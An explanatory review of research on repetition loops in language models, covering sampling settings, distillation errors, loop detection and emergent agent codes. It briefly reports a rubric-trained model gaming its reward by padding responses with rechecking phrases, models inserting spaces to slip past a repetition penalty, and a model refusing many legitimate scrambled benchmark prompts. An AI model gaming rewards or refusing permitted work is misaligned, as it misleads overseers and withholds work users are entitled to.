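Raising the temperature may not help if the software applies the threshold first, as llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, does by default. If only one token is left after the threshold, no temperature can change the outcome. Other software applies the temperature first, so a low temperature makes locking easier. For example, at a temperature of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.9, a looping token needs an original probability of only 0.823 to lock.

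Without the threshold, a model can leave any loop, but at a temperature of 0.6 many loops still ran to the length limit. At a temperature of 1, 24 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they reached the limit. None from Llama-3.1-8B did, but that model produced only 47% of the items the prompts requested, compared with 66% under its usual settings.

### What repetition penalties can and cannot fix

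Penalties lower the scores from which the program calculates token probabilities. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount that grows with each appearance.

In the example above, a presence penalty of 1 would lower the looping token's probability from 0.97 to about 0.92, provided that the alternatives have not yet appeared in the text. This is below the threshold of 0.95, so at least one other token becomes available. But if further copies raise the looping token's original probability to 0.99, its penalised probability is about 0.97, and it is again the only one available. Strong enough self-reinforcement therefore overcomes a fixed penalty, but a growing penalty can still counter it as long as the penalty eventually outweighs the model's preference for the looping token over unused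 ones.

Chen and Wang tested this by repeating 150 passages in each of the eleven models and checking whether the last ten copies were completely locked. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Setting | Passages still locked |
|---|---|
| No threshold | 0% |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Threshold and presence penalty | 19–100% |
| Threshold and frequency penalty, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
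| Threshold and frequency penalty, whole text | 0% |
| Threshold and DRY | 0–2% |

A frequency penalty that counts only the last 64 tokens soon stops growing, which is why it leaves so many passages stuck repeating. Counting the whole text avoids this but also penalizes words that any long answer needs. With a mild penalty that counted the last 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the requested items.

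DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more selective. It penalises a token only if it would extend a copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. At the default settings, the penalty is 0.8 after a match of two tokens, 4.3 after five and about 70 after ten. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that, in tests on three small models, DRY reduced the share of steps extending a copied run of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Making changes just as often, but without regard to matches, left the share at 12.1%.

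To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. As a result, a short line of data, such as a name, a colon and a value, never builds up a long match, so its penalty stays small however often the line recurs. Chen and Wang found this gap in theory, then confirmed it by inserting colons into looping sentences at regular intervals. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the locked sentences stayed locked under DRY, but with one after every eight, only 0.2% did. When models generated text freely, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between places where it stops matching.

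Their remedy adds a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, regardless of punctuation. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 looped until the length limit under DRY alone, and none did with the extra penalty.

The two papers report different effects of DRY on accuracy. *Don't Repeat Yourself* found no meaningful loss on standard tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems with much smaller models. DRY penalises the repeated expressions that such problems require. In one solution, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Model size and problem difficulty may explain much of the difference between the papers. DRY also checked more of the preceding text in the second study, but shortening that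 range recovered only part of the loss. Replacing DRY's penalty with the new count-based one restored the usual accuracy, though one of the 1,800 structured outputs still looped to the limit.

Penalties also remove repetition that the user wants. When prompts asked for a sentence, chorus or fixed line several times, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time under their usual settings and about 10% of the time under DRY. In a related test, the models had to copy the same note into every record of a table or file. Under DRY, they avoided the penalty by inserting extra spaces into the later copies to break the match, so those copies were no longer exact.

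## Why do reasoning models go in circles, and is it ever useful?

Self-reinforcement helps explain why a model stays in a verbatim loop. It explains less about semantic loops, in which the wording keeps changing, and it does not explain why a model's reasoning stops advancing in the first place.

Pipis and colleagues examined training as a possible cause of looping. They ran nine open models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at six temperatures between 0 and 1, sampling 20 responses per problem at each temperature. All the models looped less as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. In the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, the looping rate fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion.

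OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning it was trained on text that QwQ-32B wrote. It looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop just as rarely, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning. Harder steps should produce more of these errors, which fits the finding that most of the models looped more on hard problems.

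Several ordinary chat models from the same families barely looped. Reasoning models learn from chains of thought that are full of restating, checking and backtracking, so they can always take a step back to an earlier point.

### When restating a fact is the most probable step

Suppose at some point in a proof, the teacher writes the correct next line with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the student cannot tell this proof from four others, each needing a different next line. Restating a fact is the same easy step in all five.

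Training pushes the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. On average over the five proofs, it minimises this loss:

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ

Here p is the teacher's probability for the easy step, and n is the number of hard steps that the student confuses. The student gives the easy step probability q₀ and the hard steps probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Since these must add up to one, the loss is lowest at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n, which are the frequencies of the steps across all five proofs.

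With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating the fact has probability 0.3 and each possible next line has probability 0.7/5, or 0.14. Moving forward has a total probability of 0.7, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is the restatement. The same would happen if the student confused only three next lines, because each would have probability 0.7/3, or about 0.23. After the restatement, the probabilities are much the same, so the student restates the fact again. Pipis and colleagues call this pattern in the probabilities "risk aversion".

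To see whether a transformer behaves this way, they trained one with about 85 million parameters to find routes through small networks of points. In each network, a start point leads to a hub, and five separate paths run from the hub to different end points, one of which is the goal. In the training examples, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the hub is hard.

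Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, well below the 20% it would have reached by picking a path at random and following it. With shorter paths, the model learned the right choice more easily and the loops almost disappeared.

The team also looked for this pattern in a real chain of thought. They cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's reasoning on the letter-pairing problem just before its final loop and had both student and teacher continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5, as judge, found one of the key insights in 1 of 50 continuations from the student and 34 of 50 from the teacher. These results fit the account, but they come from one trace, and nobody can list every possible next step in real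 reasoning and measure its probability.

### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also move forward, fail, start again and fail in the same way. In a second experiment, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples so that every path from the hub was equally likely. Each walk followed a path to its end and, if that was not the goal, returned to the start and tried again. A model that copied these examples exactly would give each path a probability of 0.2.

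The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but its errors tended to favour the same paths on each return to the hub. With greedy decoding, this slight bias made the model choose the same path repeatedly. It visited its most frequent path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

Between one visit to the hub and the next, the top-ranked option stayed the same 80% of the time, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent. Self-reinforcement, in which the model repeats a choice because it is already in the text, can explain at most part of this, because the second-ranked option, which greedy decoding did not take, also stayed the same 60% of the time.

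The trace in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restarting from the same contradiction shows something similar. The problem was about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in the even positions. Then it set the last digit aside but still required the other three even positions to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. After identifying this contradiction, it made the same mistake five more times.

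When the teacher, QwQ-32B, continued the student's trace from the first contradiction, it found and corrected the error in all five greedy continuations. Later in the trace, the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When the teacher continued from that point, it also looped every time. This suggests that a long stretch of confused reasoning can cause even a more capable model to loop.

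The two mechanisms can combine to make a failed attempt more probable than an untried one. Another version of the task had ten paths, and the training examples took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. A model that cannot tell the paths apart gives each a probability of 0.1. Once it has tried a wrong path, it can recognise that path, which the training examples revisit with probability 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding takes the failed path again. The team suggests this may explain why the model visited its most frequent path almost 17 times on average.

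### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

Raising the temperature helps the model leave a loop, but it doesn't correct the probabilities the model learned. In a version of the risk-aversion task whose training examples also explored some wrong paths, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67 tokens. If it had matched the probabilities in those examples exactly, they would have averaged 25. The model reached the goal in 72% of cases, while an exact match would nearly always have reached it within the same limit.

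Raising the temperature worked much better when the errors were small. In the task with five equally likely paths, it lifted accuracy to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as an exact copy's. Real models look more like the harder case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped but still wrote longer chains of thought than QwQ-32B, so counting loops alone would miss the extra length.

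Pipis and colleagues removed the fault itself by changing the training examples. When they reduced the probability of each already-tried path by 0.1 in those examples, the model reached the goal every time under greedy decoding without revisiting a path. For real models, they propose adding short hints to the parts of the teacher model's reasoning that are hard for the student model to learn, but they have not tested this.

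### What happens when a loop begins

Duan and colleagues' benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve long arithmetic, such as computing square roots to hundreds of decimal places, and four involve logic or planning, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The instructions forbid skipping any step. Loop rates on LoopBench therefore measure how vulnerable a model is to looping, not how often it loops in ordinary use. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped on 62% of LoopBench problems and 7% of AIME 2025 problems.

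The team separates numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14% | 36% |

Numerical loops were common in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping, which seems to contradict the results on AIME. In both families in the table, however, statement loops were rarer in larger models, and only numerical loops did not consistently follow this trend. Statement loops are the fairer comparison because the explanation based on errors in learning is about steps in an argument.

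Numerical loops tended to begin when a long calculation filled the recent text with repeating digits, while statement loops typically began after the model had repeatedly tried to correct itself. The team compared 50 looping responses with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were most frequent just before the loop, where they also drew the most attention from later tokens. This is a correlation, and these words would also become more frequent if the model were stuck for some other reason.

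Once the text began to repeat, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped abruptly towards zero. After several rounds, its internal activity at a given word was almost identical each time. Simple classifiers using this activity could tell looping from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy. But by then the repetition is already visible in the text, so it would be more useful to know whether the internal state gives any warning beforehand.

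To find out, the team scored each sentence with one of these classifiers and kept a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The score xᵢ is higher when sentence i looks more like part of a loop, and r is the average score in normal reasoning. One loop-like sentence barely raises the total, but a series of them adds up. The method flags a loop when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

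Across eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, typically 40 to 50 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Flagging a loop as soon as the total crossed the threshold caught somewhat more loops but increased the false alarm rate to between 40% and 62%.

The tests used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rarer. If 10% of responses looped, and the alarm caught 76% of loops and wrongly flagged 28% of normal responses, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts the model to try another approach, but not if it cuts off the model's reasoning.

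### When does going back help?

Going back is sometimes the only way to succeed. In the task with five equally likely paths, a model that never returned to the start would reach the goal in 20% of cases. A model that could return, and chose its path with some randomness, succeeded in about 99% because it usually took a different path the next time.

The same distinction appears in real chains of thought. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, divided 400 of R1's chains of thought into stages. R1 typically restates the problem, works through to a first answer and then reconsiders it, often several times. In some of these later rounds, R1 follows a new approach to its end. In others, it drops a new idea almost at once or goes back over something it has already checked, which the researchers call rumination.

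In one problem, R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, sit together. It first treated the three as a block and got 5! × 3! = 720, the correct answer. It then tried fixing Pierre's seat and got 240, because it counted only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle. The second method was a sensible check, and the mismatch was a reason to look for an error. But in its thirteenth round R1 repeated the calculation that gives 240 and still had not settled which answer was right, and in its twentieth it got 480.

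Marjanović and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning leads to better answers. For each of 30 AIME problems, they sorted 50 responses by length. On average, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with smaller numbers and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits.

Because the comparison is between responses to the same problem, differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall. The comparison still does not prove that extra reasoning causes errors, since a response may grow long because it went wrong early. The researchers suggest both possibilities. Some long responses pursue a wrong approach until the end, while others find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check and finish with a different one. On easier school problems, cutting R1's reasoning short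 and asking for an answer at once nearly halved the number of tokens without much loss of accuracy, so much of the checking there added little.

### When looping responses are the more accurate ones

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, directly compared the accuracy of looping and non-looping responses and got results that point in opposite directions. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained two further versions using rubrics, which are checklists that another model uses to grade the reasoning. In one version, the grades were combined into a single reward for the whole response. In the other, each grade applied only to the step it concerned. Each version then produced 960 responses to AIME 2025 problems.

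| Version | Flagged as looping | Accuracy if flagged | Accuracy if not | Self-correction phrases per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| One reward per response | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| Rewards for each step | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

Looping responses were more accurate than the rest in the original model, but less than half as accurate as the rest in the version with one reward per response.

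The definition of looping probably explains much of this. A response counted as looping if it met any one of four conditions: more than 20 self-correction phrases, the heading "Step 1" more than once, other repeated step headings, or more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. The original model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, so at most about 4% of its responses (0.9/21) can have contained more than 20. Nearly all of its flagged responses must therefore have met one of the other conditions. A response could meet one by starting again at "Step 1" after spotting an error, or by working roughly through the problem and then writing out a clean solution.

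The version with one reward per response averaged 25 self-correction phrases, above the threshold. Its reward favoured visible effort such as rechecking, so the model learned to produce more of it. On one geometry problem, it wrote 34 revision phrases over about 31,000 characters and ran out of space before giving an answer, which guarantees a wrong result. A response that repeats "Step 1" can still be correct.

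The proportion of orderly restarts to endless revisions can reverse the comparison, even if neither kind of response changes. Suppose that responses with an orderly restart are right 30% of the time and endless revisions 5% of the time. If restarts make up 90% of a model's flagged responses, the flagged responses are right 27.5% of the time. If restarts make up only 30%, that accuracy falls to 12.5%, but a single loop rate doesn't show the difference because it counts both kinds together.

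Problem difficulty may also matter, because the figures combine responses to all 30 problems. If a model restarts mainly on hard problems, its flagged responses will be less accurate even when restarting helps. Xie and colleagues interpret the step-by-step version's 42.5% as a sign of productive reflection, but those responses were about ten points less accurate than the rest. A fairer test would compare responses to the same problem, or prevent the model from going back in some responses and see whether their accuracy falls.

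### Do the results extend to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In principle, the argument about confused steps applies to models of any size that learn by imitating text. Pipis and colleagues argue that it can also apply to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own best attempts, which it may not be able to reproduce reliably. In their only direct comparison, a short period of reinforcement learning had little effect on looping, which occurred in 43% of a Phi-4 reasoning model's responses before the training and 45% after it.

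Loop rates vary widely between models. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each produced statement loops on about 0.3% of LoopBench, or two problems in 700, and neither looped on AIME 2025. ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.6, also a commercial model, looped on 16% of LoopBench, mostly by repeating digits. All three models date from 2025, and outsiders can count loops only in the text that a company shows them. OpenAI, for example, did not release the chains of thought of o1, its first reasoning model.

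More recent evidence is indirect because it does not measure looping. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as by reversing the order of the words, and told each model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two open models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused many of the scrambled prompts. These results show that a weakness in small open models can be nearly absent from the strongest ones.

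Larger models may also loop only on problems harder than these. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for any model, however large, some problems are hard enough to cause loops. Contest problems that a frontier model solves easily cannot test this conjecture. Frontier models do show related behaviour, including what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which a model alternates between two candidate answers.

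## How do people and programs decide that a text is looping?

A looping rate depends on the rule for what counts as a loop. Xie and colleagues' rule, for instance, put orderly restarts and endless revisions in the same category. Most rules measure only surface features of a text, such as how often words recur or how predictable they are. Four invented 60-word texts show where these rules succeed and fail.

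| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Room table | "Room 1 checked and clean. Room 2 checked and clean." and so on for 12 rooms, with "dirty" for rooms 5 and 9 |
| Verbatim loop | "So the answer is twelve." 12 times |
| Endless list | "Testing 1: no solution found. Testing 2: no solution found." and so on up to 12 |
| Semantic loop | "The total must be even. Is that right? Two odd numbers were added, which gives an even result. Let me verify: odd plus odd is always even. Hold on, could it be odd? No, adding a pair of odds never produces one. Then again, maybe parity deserves another look. Sum of two odds: even. I should confirm this before continuing." |

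The room table stops because there are only 12 rooms. The other three texts stop only because they reach a length limit.

### Counting repeated sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens in a row. A simple measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that have already appeared earlier in the text:

repeated share = 1 − (number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams)

If each word or number counts as one token, a 60-word text has 58 three-token sequences. The verbatim loop contains five different ones, so its repeated share is 1 − 5/58, or 91%. The semantic loop repeats no three-token sequence, so it scores 0%. The room table scores 33% and the endless list 36%. If all 12 rooms were clean, those two scores would be identical.

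Longer sequences produce fewer chance matches, but a single changing number can stop repeated text from matching. With five-token sequences, the verbatim loop still scores 91%, while the endless list drops to 0% because the changing numbers make every sequence different. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports a real loop in which each line had a new number and the last word varied between "Minor" and "Major". A detector that looked for an exactly repeating series of tokens missed it, but one that searched for a repeated phrase within the lines caught it.

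*When Reasoning Goes Astray* looks only at the most frequent n-gram:

rₙ = (occurrences of the most frequent n-gram) ÷ (total number of n-grams)

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* computes rₙ for sequences of two, three and four tokens, divides each value by its average in normal responses, and takes the largest result as the score. It classifies a response as repetitive if this score is at least 2. The most frequent word pair makes up 20% of all pairs in the room table, the verbatim loop and the endless list, so the score barely distinguishes them. The score also depends on the length of the repeated passage. If a 200-word paragraph repeats, its most frequent pair may be no more common than in ordinary prose, however many times the paragraph recurs.

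A score for a whole response also does not show where the repetition occurs. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right on Q*, studied models that store each learned weight in two or three bits, which saves memory but often makes them repetitive. They counted a token as repeated if it belonged to the third or a later copy of the same 32-token sequence, so a single restatement did not count. In one compressed model, before further training, repeated tokens made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens of a response and 21.1% of the text after token 8,000.

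### Compression and perplexity

The compression ratio is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. Compression programs save space by replacing repeated material with short references to an earlier copy, so a low ratio indicates repetition. A simplified version can work with whole words. It replaces any stretch of three or more words that has appeared before with a single reference and leaves the other words as they are.

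The verbatim loop then shrinks from 60 units to 6 (its first five words and one reference), a ratio of 0.10. The semantic loop doesn't shrink. The endless list has a ratio of 0.47 and the room table 0.52. Real compressors work on characters and would give different figures, but the same difficulty remains, because a well-organised table is compressible for the same reason as an endless list.

In *LoopGuard*, Xu and colleagues combined the compression ratio with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different tokens divided by the total. The type-token ratio is 8% for the verbatim loop, 27% for the endless list, 28% for the room table, and 82% for the semantic loop. It also falls as ordinary text gets longer, because common words recur, so a threshold chosen for 2,500-token responses would be wrong for 30,000-token ones.

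Perplexity measures how predictable the tokens are to a model:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on all the tokens before it. The perplexity of a verbatim loop approaches the minimum of 1 as self-reinforcement raises the probabilities, but a useful table can also have a perplexity close to 1. Suppose that, after the first row of the room table, a model gives a probability of 99% to each word or number that follows the pattern, 80% to "clean" and 20% to "dirty". The perplexity of the remaining rows is about 1.1, although the reader learns something new about a room from each row.

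Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested the idea that long, highly predictable passages are either degeneration or copies of training text. They had Pythia-6.9B continue excerpts from Wikipedia articles on four scientific and technical topics, and collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Of the 4,701 runs, 21% repeated part of the prompt. Only 41% had an exact match in the training data, and some of those were standard text such as legal disclaimers and web-page code. The unmatched examples they inspected were coherent, but the search may have missed some matches because the search tool and the model split text into tokens differently.

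High perplexity did not reliably indicate nonsense either. When Wuhrmann and colleagues scored the six-token runs without their context, even those with the highest perplexity made sense. Perplexity also depends on temperature if the probabilities are calculated after temperature is applied, as they were in this study. On the genetics prompts, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 increased the number of highly predictable runs from 1,337 to 8,787. Some of that increase was real repetition, but a lower temperature also makes the favoured tokens score as more predictable even when the text is identical.

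### How far the threshold moves the rate

Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The copies may overlap and need not be consecutive. If a sentence of p tokens repeats without a break, the stretch must contain at least 30 + 19p tokens to qualify. The five-word sentence in the verbatim loop would need 125 tokens, or 25 copies. With 12 copies, no 30-token sequence appears more than seven times, so the rule misses the loop. It would miss the endless list at any length, because every 30-token stretch contains new numbers.

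Pipis and colleagues recalculated the looping rates under other thresholds, using the same responses generated by greedy decoding:

| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 10 tokens, 40 times | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 89% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 64% | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 38% | 30% | 27% |
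| QwQ-32B | 49% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

Changing the sequence length to 20 or 40 tokens while still requiring 20 copies changed the looping rates by at most four percentage points. A looser rule that required only 10 copies of a 10-token sequence raised QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional texts it flagged were false alarms.

The thresholds can also change which model appears to loop more. Under the main rule, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model loops more often than OpenThinker3-1.5B, but under the loosest and strictest rules in the table it loops less often. The length limit of 30,000 tokens may explain the reversal under the strictest rule. A passage of more than 500 tokens cannot appear 60 times within that limit, so the rule excludes loops with cycles that long, as well as loops with shorter cycles that start too late to reach 60 repetitions.

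Comparisons between types of model need similar care because the threshold for looping varied. The team required only ten copies instead of 20 for ordinary chat models because they write shorter responses. This looser rule should have caught more loops, which makes the finding that several of these models barely looped more convincing.

### Written instructions for labellers

A labeller who reads the whole text can take its purpose into account. Zheng and colleagues wrote instructions for deciding which wrong answers to mathematics problems were repetitive errors. Under these instructions, a response is looping if a sentence, line, paragraph, formula step or single token recurs unchanged or with only trivial changes, such as a new number or one or two different words. The repetition must span at least about eight consecutive repeats or at least about 1,000 characters, and it may occur anywhere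 in the response.

The instructions count a list as a loop if it counts upwards without end or keeps testing values long after the answer is settled. They exclude a finite table or list of distinct cases, so the room table isn't a loop. They also exclude ordinary structure, such as headings and recurring parts of formulas. Rechecking or restarting in different words doesn't count either, however unproductive, so the semantic loop falls outside the definition. Because the category covers stuck text, outputs with a low rate of repetitive errors can still contain a great deal of circular reasoning.

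The labeller was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which classified every wrong answer twice without knowing which model had written it. The two passes agreed on 95.9% of the AIME responses. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the team also reported Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.88 for AIME and 0.87 for MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. The AIME value implies a chance agreement of about 66%.

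The 0.88 measures agreement between two passes by the same AI labeller, not between two people. It shows that the model applied the instructions consistently, but a mistake made in both passes also counts as agreement. The researchers read all the disagreements and doubtful cases in full and set the final labels, so the errors most likely to remain are those the model made confidently both times. The labels also cover only wrong answers. A response that solves the problem and then repeats itself until the limit, as the Phi-4 reasoning models often do, would not be counted if the scorer accepted its answer.

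### Requiring the response to hit the length limit

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* counts a response as a persistent loop only if it is repetitive and also reaches the length limit. The room table and the endless list have almost the same repetition scores, but the length condition separates them. It also excludes a repeated equation in a response that finishes normally. Similarly, *LoopGuard* requires both the type-token ratio and the compression ratio to fall below set thresholds, and the response to reach at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed.

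A rule of this kind misses any loop that the model eventually leaves, even one that lasted thousands of tokens. It also comes too late to stop a loop in progress, so Xu and colleagues used a separate detector for that. The detector monitors a window of recent text for low diversity, high compressibility and an unbroken run of very confident token choices. It intervenes only if enough of these signs appear together and further evidence indicates that the repetition is persisting.

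Reaching the token limit isn't enough to show that a response is looping either. In one response from *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, a model tried to work out a nurses' station's initial stock of bandages and kept returning to the same equations. It ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, but its wording kept changing, so the researchers classified it as excessive reflection instead of a loop. In another response, the prompt asked why a bag of sweets weighed 1,937 grams. The model correctly calculated 2,600 grams early on, then proposed one misreading after another, such as wrong quantities or a bag with its own weight. It stopped by itself after 2,583 tokens, and the log recorded no loop.

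To identify excessive reflection, the researchers count episodes in which the model checks or revises an earlier conclusion. More than five episodes indicate a problem if the later ones add little. Consecutive sentences with the same purpose count as one episode until the model makes progress or starts checking something else. Under a literal reading of this rule, the invented semantic loop counts as only one episode, because the text never stops checking the same sum. When the count is low but the text makes no progress, the researchers refer the case for further review.

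### Exempting repetition that resembles human speech

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tests whether disabling parts of models makes their output resemble aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with aphasia often repeat themselves, so an AI judge had to distinguish human-like hesitation from mechanical failure. Its instructions treat four or more full stops in a row as a failure, but not an ordinary three-dot ellipsis. They also flag strings such as "the the the the" and repeated sentences, unless the repetition seems to have a human explanation, such as stuttering or emphasis.

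An exception is useful because healthy speakers also repeat themselves. The researchers searched for any word or phrase repeated in a row, and for any sequence of at least six words or punctuation marks that recurred later. They found at least one of these kinds of repetition in 233 of 259 machine failures (90%), but also in 536 of 1,335 transcripts of healthy speakers (40%). The 90% is probably somewhat inflated, because repetition was one of the faults the judge used to select those failures.

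The judge examined only model outputs, so the exemption depends on whether the repetition resembles human speech, not on why the text repeats. A model stuck on "she, she, she" could be exempted as hesitation. A linguist and a clinician reviewed the texts that the judge flagged, so their review could reveal false alarms but not loops that the judge had wrongly exempted.

### Which rule errs on which text

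The table applies the main rules to the four invented texts. The entries for the rule that combines repetition with the length limit assume a comparison with ordinary texts of the same length.

| Measure or rule | Room table | Verbatim loop | Endless list | Semantic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-word sequences | 33% | 91% | 36% | 0% |
| Compression ratio (simplified) | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
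| Most frequent word pair | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 30 tokens, 20 times | No loop | No loop until 25 copies | No loop at any length | No loop |
| Repetition and length limit | No loop | Loop | Loop | No loop |
| Zheng and colleagues' instructions | No loop | Loop | Loop | No loop |

Any threshold on the first three measures that catches the endless list may also flag the room table. Every rule in the table misses the semantic loop. Numbers are a problem in real responses too. Duan and colleagues left numerical loops out of their early-warning method because calculations often require repeated digits.

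Even if these methods classified all four texts correctly, they would be measuring only form. They can show that a text is stuck, but not that it is uninformative, because the same string can be a loop or a coded number, as in the "red" example. They also cannot show that the model makes no use of the repetition, because the filler dots that helped DeepSeek V3 would count as highly repetitive too.

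## Do agents that invent their own codes use repetition to mean something?

A repeated string alone cannot show whether anyone reads it as a message. Researchers can learn more from signalling games, where they control both the sender and the receiver. The sender sees an input, such as a picture, and emits one or more symbols. The receiver sees the symbols and has to act on them, usually by naming the input or picking it out from several candidates. Both agents earn a reward if the receiver is right.

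The symbols start with no meanings or rules of use, and Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* how both emerge through play. Suppose that, by chance, an untrained sender emits 7 for a dog and the receiver picks the dog. The reward makes both choices more likely next time, and after many rounds 7 may reliably lead the receiver to pick dogs. This process doesn't favour codes that people would find natural. In one experiment covered by the survey, agents trained on photographs did nearly as well with patches of random noise, so their symbols probably didn't stand for things like dogs and cars.

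### Long messages when length is free

In the guessing game of Chaabouni and colleagues, the 1,000 inputs varied in frequency, as words do in a language. The most common came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols, including an end marker.

With alphabets of 5 to 40 symbols, these agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, whereas human languages tend to give common words short forms. Messages in general were close to the maximum length. The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each input occurs. "Random typing" means pressing keys at random until hitting the end marker.

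| Alphabet size | Trained agents | Random typing | Shortest possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 29.4 | 21.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 1.9 |

With 1,000 symbols available, one symbol and the end marker are enough to identify an input. Yet when the length limit was 11, the speaker sent messages such as 288, 466, 466, 466, 418, 144, 113, 615, 638, 615. Some symbols were much more common than others, which would produce some repeats by chance. But in over 97.5% of the runs with a length limit of 30, the most common symbols followed themselves more often than their overall frequency would suggest.

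Repetition also grew with the permitted message length. Chaabouni and colleagues measured this with a 40-symbol alphabet by comparing message lengths before and after removing repeats. The same comparison found no such repetition in two human languages.

The team then made length costly by adding a charge for each symbol to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error in naming the input + α × message length

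With 40 symbols and α at 0.5, the average message length fell from 29.4 to 7.2, and common inputs received shorter messages than rare ones. Messages that short leave little room for long runs. The agents also learned more slowly and failed more often, and when the length penalty was too high they could not develop a working code.

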